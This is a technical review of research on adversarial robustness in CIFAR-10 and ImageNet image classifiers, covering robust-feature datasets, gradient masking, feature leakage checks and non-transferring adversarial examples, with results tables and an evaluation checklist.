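The test at 8/255 was much harder than the one in the 2019 paper. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a little over one brightness level. Moving every value by eight levels makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, about seven times as long. But neither budget includes every change the other allows, so a failure at 8/255 doesn't refute a claim about 0.25.

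Tsilivis and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had published. They used budgets closer to the original ones, 128/255 (almost exactly 0.5) and 64/255 (almost exactly 0.25).

| Network | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 128/255 | AA, ℓ2 128/255 | AA, ℓ2 64/255 | AA, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% | 0.09% |
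| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% | 1.21% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% | 4.65% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% | 0.05% |

At the smallest budget, all four networks kept some accuracy, but even the best, VGG11 with 26.33%, was well below the 48% reported in 2019. The dataset rebuilt from the ℓ∞-trained network gave lower accuracy at the same budget, between 4% and 20%. The adv-KIP data gave 31.41% for VGG11 and 0.69% for ResNet20, so the same images can look moderately useful or useless depending on the network.

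The simple CNN lost only a point and a half of accuracy under ℓ2 PGD. This is a warning sign, because an effective attack should do some damage to an ordinary small network at that budget. On this dataset, ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 left ResNet20 with 0.08% accuracy, so its gradients were good enough for that attack, but ℓ2 PGD left it with 35.71%, compared with 0.19% under AutoAttack. The size of the gradient may be the reason. An ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, and code that guards against division by zero can prevent a tiny gradient from being scaled up properly.

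### What data augmentation changes

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual random flipping and cropping of training images. They built their own robust dataset from an ℓ2-trained network, trained a ResNet-18 on it for 50 epochs with different kinds of augmentation, and tested it with AutoAttack.

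| Augmentation | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flip | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crop | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flip and crop | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flip, crop and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Flipping and cropping raised clean accuracy by four points and more than doubled robust accuracy. With both, the network's robust accuracy was 19.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% at that budget, using a larger network and a weaker set of attacks. The two results are close, which suggests that masking did not inflate the earlier figure by much.

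Masking was also much milder in this experiment. At 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under 1,000-step PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a gap of two points. The gap was more than 50 points for the simple CNN of Tsilivis and colleagues at 8/255. Augmentation could account for the difference by making it harder for a network to reach zero training loss and keep inflating its logits. But the two groups also used different networks and trained for very different lengths of time, 50 epochs against as many as 2,000. Augmentation can't be the whole reason, because even without it the ResNet-18 did better than the ResNet20 in the previous table.

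Li and colleagues then tested whether the robust images would still help a network trained on them by a different method. They compared ordinary supervised learning with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representation and ran AutoAttack on the network and classifier together at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

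For this test, they built the images from ℓ∞-robust networks. Supervised learning kept 3.52% accuracy when the source network was supervised and 2.21% when it was contrastively trained. The worst of the four learning methods kept 0.23% and 1.16%, respectively. With natural images, the worst method kept 0.00%.

On the robust version of CIFAR-10, every method reached at least 79% of the clean accuracy it reached on natural images. The networks therefore learned useful information from the robust images, but what they learned wasn't robust.

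Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone can't make a model robust, and that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data. Their results with unlabelled learning are good evidence against the broad claim that a dataset of robust features will make any model robust, whatever the training method. They are weaker evidence against the 2019 claim, which concerned supervised training and used features from a supervised network. The masked and diffusion models scored slightly higher than the others, but Li and colleagues tested those two with AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which lacks Square Attack, so the lead may not be real.

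### Do non-robust features come back?

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiment with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They used ℓ∞ budgets throughout and trained with flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes.

| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
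| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Between 3/255 and 8/255, nearly all the benefit of the robust dataset disappeared. At 5/255 the network kept 9.3%.

These figures all come from a single attack, 100 steps of PGD aimed at one wrong class per image, so the higher ones are probably too high. The 61.6% for adversarial training seems high compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with an untargeted attack on a similar network. A stronger attack could lower the 2.0% by at most two points, so this concern doesn't apply to it. The 42.2% at 3/255 still has to be tested with AutoAttack.

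Crawford and colleagues wanted to know what kind of weakness the successful attacks had used. An attack might exploit a non-robust feature, which is a real pattern in the data, or it might exploit an accidental flaw in one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug. Networks that start from different random weights tend to learn the same patterns but should have different accidental flaws. They therefore trained four more copies of each network from new starting weights and showed them the images that had fooled the original. Their measure is

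> JS_Δ = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / (average JS for natural images of the two classes)

F is the average output of the four copies, x is the clean image and x′ is the attacked one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between the copies' outputs for a natural image of the original class and for one of the attacker's class. A result near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the image with a real picture of the attacker's class would. A result near 0 means that the attack barely changed their output, and that it probably exploited a bug in the original network.

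To check the measure, they made adversarial examples designed to fool only the original ordinary network. When they applied random flips, crops and colour changes to these images, the network returned to the right answer in 85.7% of cases, compared with 4.5% for standard PGD examples. This supports the idea that the two kinds of example differ.

Bugs do not seem to have caused the robust dataset's poor results. If they had, most of the attacks should have had little effect on the copies, but at 8/255, JS_Δ was below 0.1 for only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset. The share was 36.6% for the adversarially trained network at the same budget.

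That comparison at one budget is limited evidence, because the share of bugs fell for every network as the attack's budget grew beyond what it needed. PGD keeps changing an image after the network's answer has changed. At budgets where about a tenth of the images were still classified correctly, the shares were fairly similar, at 30.9% for the robust dataset (5/255) and 24.5% for adversarial training (16/255). A more useful measure is the budget attacks needed to change the features that all the copies had learned, which was about 8/255 for the robust dataset and 32/255 for adversarial training.

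Crawford and colleagues also repeated the 2019 construction using the network trained on the robust dataset as the source. The new images mostly looked like the random images the descent had started from, as in a dataset built from an ordinary network. If the source network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like their targets, as the first generation had.

They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged. In their view, robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust components without learning the whole robust feature. A dataset can contain a robust feature, but ordinary training doesn't force the network to use it robustly.

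Another possibility is that all four copies learned faint patterns that the construction added to the images, since they trained on the same altered images as the original network. Those patterns would also transfer between copies and be easily disrupted by small changes, but natural images of frogs and trucks might not contain them. In that case, the assumption that the descent leaves other features unchanged would be false. Building a robust dataset by a different method and checking whether the same weaknesses appear would distinguish the two cases.

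### Which explanation fits which result

The explanations partly answer different questions. Masking explains why the small networks of Tsilivis and colleagues scored so high against PGD, but not why those networks weren't robust. That requires an account like those of Li or Crawford and their colleagues.

Masking did not occur in every model. Plain ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 reduced ResNet20's accuracy to 7.35%, 0.20% and 0.08% on the three datasets that Tsilivis and colleagues tried, and it reduced the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' ResNet-50 to 2.0%. PGD had therefore already exposed the weakness of these models without AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues said they could not explain ResNet20's poor results on adv-KIP data. They guessed that it learns different features from the other networks, which would fit the view that the features learned from a dataset depend on the model.

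The masked networks had also trained for up to 2,000 epochs without augmentation, under a procedure that let the logits grow without limit. The altered images contributed to the masking, but this procedure probably did too. Training on unaltered images with the same procedure would show how much each contributed.

A modest version of the 2019 claim holds. At small budgets, ordinary training on the robust dataset gives more robustness than ordinary training on natural images. Li and colleagues confirmed this with AutoAttack, measuring accuracy of 12.37% at 4/255 and 19.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with almost zero for ordinary training on natural images. The headline figure of 48% at 0.25 is plausible for a ResNet-50 trained with augmentation. The logit-based loss that Ilyas and colleagues tried should have worked despite simple overconfidence, and their model's accuracy fell sharply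 as the budget grew, unlike that of the simple CNN. But Tsilivis and colleagues got lower results, which show that the figure doesn't carry over to other networks and training recipes.

Tsilivis and colleagues wrote that their results had shattered a long-standing claim. That is fair if the claim is that the dataset can replace adversarial training, but too strong if it is the original paper's claim of some robustness at budgets where some appears to exist. At 8/255, the budget most CIFAR-10 papers use, no network trained on any of these datasets kept more than 2% accuracy under a suitable attack.

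The phrase "data alone" can also mislead, because the 2019 construction starts from an adversarially trained network. Someone still has to do that training, which takes a lot of compute, and the new network ends up less robust than the original.

### Checks for a robust dataset

1. Write down the norm and budget of the claim, and test those first. Then raise the budget in small steps until accuracy meets that of ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, every whole brightness level from 1 to 8 is a sensible range, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. A single test at 3/255 would have made Crawford and colleagues' dataset look useful, and a single test at 8/255 would have made it look worthless.

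2. Train several architectures on the data, including a residual network and at least one design that differs from the source model. Use several random seeds for each. For VGG11 on the rebuilt 2019 dataset, PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of more than eight points over three runs.

3. Train each architecture adversarially on the original images and run the same attacks on it. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell whether 20% is a good result for a small network or a sign of failure.

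4. Add two cheaper controls. Train on the original images with exactly the same recipe, to see what the recipe does by itself, and on a dataset built from an ordinary network, to see what the construction does.

5. Repeat the training with and without augmentation, and for a normal number of epochs. Don't use PGD accuracy to choose the learning rate or the stopping point. Clean accuracy on validation images is safer, or robust accuracy under an attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

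6. Compare PGD using cross-entropy with a gradient attack that uses logit differences, and with a black-box attack. A large gap between the first and either of the others points to overconfidence. Then run AutoAttack and report the per-input worst case, as for any other defence.

7. During training, record the network's confidence and the size of its gradients separately for images it gets right and images it gets wrong. If PGD accuracy starts to climb after the training loss has reached zero, divide the logits by a constant and attack again before believing the improvement.

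## Measure whether a dataset contains cues it is said to lack

Besides their robust dataset, Ilyas and colleagues built others in which only non-robust features were meant to predict the labels. Networks trained on these images could classify normal photographs, which they took as evidence that non-robust features are useful patterns in the data. But some of that accuracy could have come from faint robust features left in the images, known as robust-feature leakage, which attacking the trained network won't reveal.

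### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network to alter the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label, so a picture that still looked like a frog might be labelled "ship". Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

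For the random-target set, they drew each target at random from all the classes. For the fixed-shift set, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad groups.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
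| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the choice of target matters

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain the difference with an example. Suppose a feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1. The attack cannot reverse the feature's sign, so the feature is robust.

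In unaltered images, the feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" are really cats, and the attack raises their feature to 1.1. The other half are dogs, and the attack raises theirs to −0.9. The average is 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", whereas both would be zero without the attack. A linear classifier can learn from this small difference that a positive value means "cat", and it then classifies every unaltered image correctly. A very weak leak in the training set can therefore produce high accuracy on the test set.

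With a fixed shift, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a feature of 0.9, and every dog is labelled "cat" and has a feature of −0.9. A classifier that learns from this feature gets every normal image wrong. Robust features in the fixed-shift training set should therefore lower accuracy on normal images, and a network trained on that set that still classifies them well must have learned something else.

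The 20-point gap between the two CIFAR-10 results doesn't measure the leakage. Robust features may help a little in the random-target set, but they mislead the classifier in the fixed-shift set, so accuracy could fall even if nothing had leaked.

Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-shift network against the shifted labels, to see how often its answers reflected the visible content of the training images. Its answers matched the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When they built the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. That attack added few non-robust features that predicted the new labels, so the network learned from the images' visible content.

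### Goh's check for leakage

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how well robust features alone could predict the labels. His check has four steps.

1. Take features from a robust model. Goh used the ten class scores of a robust linear model trained on CIFAR-10, each of which is a weighted sum of the pixel values.
2. Confirm that the features are robust. Goh required that a feature stay useful for at least one class under the worst ℓ2 change of length 0.25. As an alternative, he required that the model's prediction stay the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images. His features met both conditions.
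3. Fit a linear classifier to the relabelled dataset, using only these features as inputs.
4. Test the classifier on unaltered images with their true labels, and compare the result with guessing.

Linear features make the second step exact. For a feature aᵀx, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the value by at most ε times the length of a. In a companion comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh writes the usefulness that remains under attack as

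> E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

Here f is the scaled feature, and s is the standard deviation of aᵀx. The formula replaces the attack, so masked gradients can't affect the answer.

The classifier scored 23.5% when trained on the random-target set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-shift set. Goh concluded that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points "out of 88%" on the random-target set. He found no leakage in the fixed-shift set, where the robust features pushed accuracy below chance. He thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy there.

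The 88% figure appears to be a mistake. It matches the Restricted ImageNet result of 87.9%, but Goh's features and test images came from CIFAR-10, where the network scored 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%. The robust features scored 13.5 points above that and the full network 53.3 points above it, so the leak could account for about a quarter of what the network had learned.

Another result from Ilyas and colleagues suggests leakage. They built a random-target set by attacking the adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it still reached 25.2% accuracy. An attack on a robust network has to work mainly through robust features, and in the fixed-shift version of the same set those features led the new network to wrong predictions.

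Engstrom and colleagues replied that Goh's concern was valid and had been one of their main reasons for making the fixed-shift set. They said leakage doesn't affect their main thesis because that set controls for it. The revised version of the 2019 paper cites Goh's check and describes robust features in the random-target set as only approximately uncorrelated with the labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also used a fixed permutation of the labels for this reason when training what it calls a negative-robust classifier.

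A fixed shift is a good but imperfect control, because some broad robust features still help predict the shifted labels. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, five of the six animal classes shift to another animal, and three of the four vehicle classes to another vehicle. A network that could only tell animals from vehicles, and guessed within each group, would score 20% on the true labels. That is far below 43.7%, so non-robust features must still have contributed. But because robust features alone can beat chance, it is worth running Goh's check on the fixed-shift set too, as he did, before treating any score above 10% as proof that non-robust features contributed.

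### Universal perturbations

Leakage matters more when the accuracy to be explained is low. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to many different images. These patterns often contain recognisable shapes, such as a faint bird's head. The team asked whether they also contain useful non-robust features.

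The experiment used ImageNet-M10, a set of photographs in ten broad groups, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained on a random-target set made with universal perturbations scored 26.5% on normal images, while a network trained on a set made with ordinary adversarial examples scored 78.7%. Leaked robust features could conceivably have produced all of the 26.5%.

As a control, Park and colleagues made a second set with universal perturbations but shifted each label to the next class in a cycle. The best network trained on it scored 19.1%. They concluded that leakage couldn't explain the whole signal, because the robust features in this set pointed to the wrong class and accuracy was still well above 10%. The drop of 7.4 points is consistent with some leakage in the random-target set but doesn't show how much, for the same reason as before.

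They also adapted Goh's check by fitting a linear classifier to the random-target set, using representations from several deep networks instead of a linear model's scores.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on normal images |
| --- | --- |
| The ordinary network that the perturbations were made against | 36.9% |
| An ordinary network with different starting weights | 35.0% |
| An ordinary network of another design | 26.4% |
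| An adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues compared the last figure with the 26.5% from training a network from scratch, and again concluded that leakage explained only part of the signal. The margin is thin, since the robust features supplied 12.3 of the 16.5 points above guessing, or about three quarters. The comparison is also uneven, because the features came from networks that had already learned from correctly labelled photographs. That earlier training probably explains how two of the ordinary networks beat training from scratch.

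The control set is better evidence, but a few broad robust features that survive the shift might be enough to explain the modest score of 19.1%. Park and colleagues fitted their robust features only to the random-target set. Fitting them to the control set as well would show whether robust features alone could produce that score.

In a separate experiment that used no training, Park and colleagues multiplied a universal perturbation by larger and larger factors and added it to images. If the perturbation contained faint robust features, an adversarially trained network should eventually have responded to them. Ordinary networks responded more strongly as the factor grew, but the adversarially trained one didn't respond at any scale they tried. It did respond to a perturbation made against it, so it wasn't insensitive to all perturbations. This is fairly good evidence that robust features,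 or at least the ones this network used, weren't the main signal.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

An adversarial example doesn't have to contain any useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that PGD may well add some as it goes. If planes usually appear against a blue sky, an attack that pushes a dog towards "plane" may make the picture bluer. To avoid this, he trained ten extra networks and changed the attack to minimise

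> L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct class and fᵢ one of the extra networks. The attack has to make f predict t while the extra networks still predict y. Nakkiran then built fixed-shift sets from CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with the new attack, and trained a new network on each.

| Attack used to build the set | Success against another new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
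| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network at least 98% of the time. But new networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned almost nothing about the true classes. Instead, they learned to recognise the pictures by their visible content and gave the shifted label.

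The low scores don't prove that the images contained no target features. The second term of the loss rewards changes that make the other networks more certain of the original class, so the attack may have strengthened that class's features as well as avoided the target's. In a fixed-shift set, stronger features of the original class lead the network to predict the shifted label and could hide a weak signal from the target's features.

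A random-target set is less prone to this problem, because the original class then gives little information about the new label. Crawford and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

| Set | Ordinary PGD examples | Non-transferring examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random target | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Fixed shift | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% accuracy is close to guessing, so the examples kept almost no learnable features of the target class, robust or non-robust. Crawford and colleagues still caution that some non-robust features may leak into examples made this way and could be hard to remove completely.

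Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They welcomed his result as more evidence that examples transfer because different networks learn the same features. They also argued that networks trained on the fixed-shift set rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% from their own experiment. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, however, the network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often, so which features a network relies on more seems to depend on how the tester builds the set and trains the network.

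Nakkiran's other example shows why a network's weakness is poor evidence about its training data. He generated pictures that were each almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise and one label in ten wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds despite ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The data contained no fragile pattern for the network to learn, and stopping after one epoch gave a robust network.

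### What the linear check can bound

Goh called his 23.5% a weak lower bound, because features from a deep robust network might predict the labels better than weighted sums of pixels. A score near 10% therefore shows only that a linear classifier couldn't make useful predictions from the features the tester tried, and the dataset could still contain robust features.

Features from a deeper network are harder to certify as robust. Park and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.6% of clean images correctly but only 59.2% under attack, so it probably relied on some non-robust features. If the linear classifier uses those too, the result overstates the leak. With a linear robust model, the tester knows that the features are robust but may miss most of the leakage. Using a deep one could lead the tester to overestimate or underestimate it.

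Goh certified his features against changes of length 0.25, but Ilyas and colleagues had allowed changes of 0.5 when they built the dataset. A feature can withstand the smaller change and fail under the larger one, so part of the 23.5% may come from features that count as non-robust at 0.5. Repeating the certification at 0.5 would settle this, and for linear features it needs only the formula above.

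The check also doesn't show which features a network used. Robust and non-robust features may give the right answer on the same images, so subtracting 23.5 from 63.3 doesn't measure how much the non-robust ones contributed. Scoring the fixed-shift network against both sets of labels comes closer to showing this, because the two kinds of feature then lead to different answers.

The definition of a non-robust feature also covers features whose useful part is entirely robust. In his companion comment, Goh mixes a robust feature that predicts the label with a fragile one that doesn't. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust because it predicts the label and a small change can reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but argue that the fixed-shift experiment rules it out as an explanation. If the features were such mixtures, the attack would reverse only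 the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the network would fail on normal images.

Someone checking a new dataset should therefore use at least two robust models, one linear and one deep, both robust at the budget used to build the data. Fitting the same classifier to features from an ordinary network provides a baseline, and fitting it to a fixed-shift version of the dataset shows whether the robust features mislead there.
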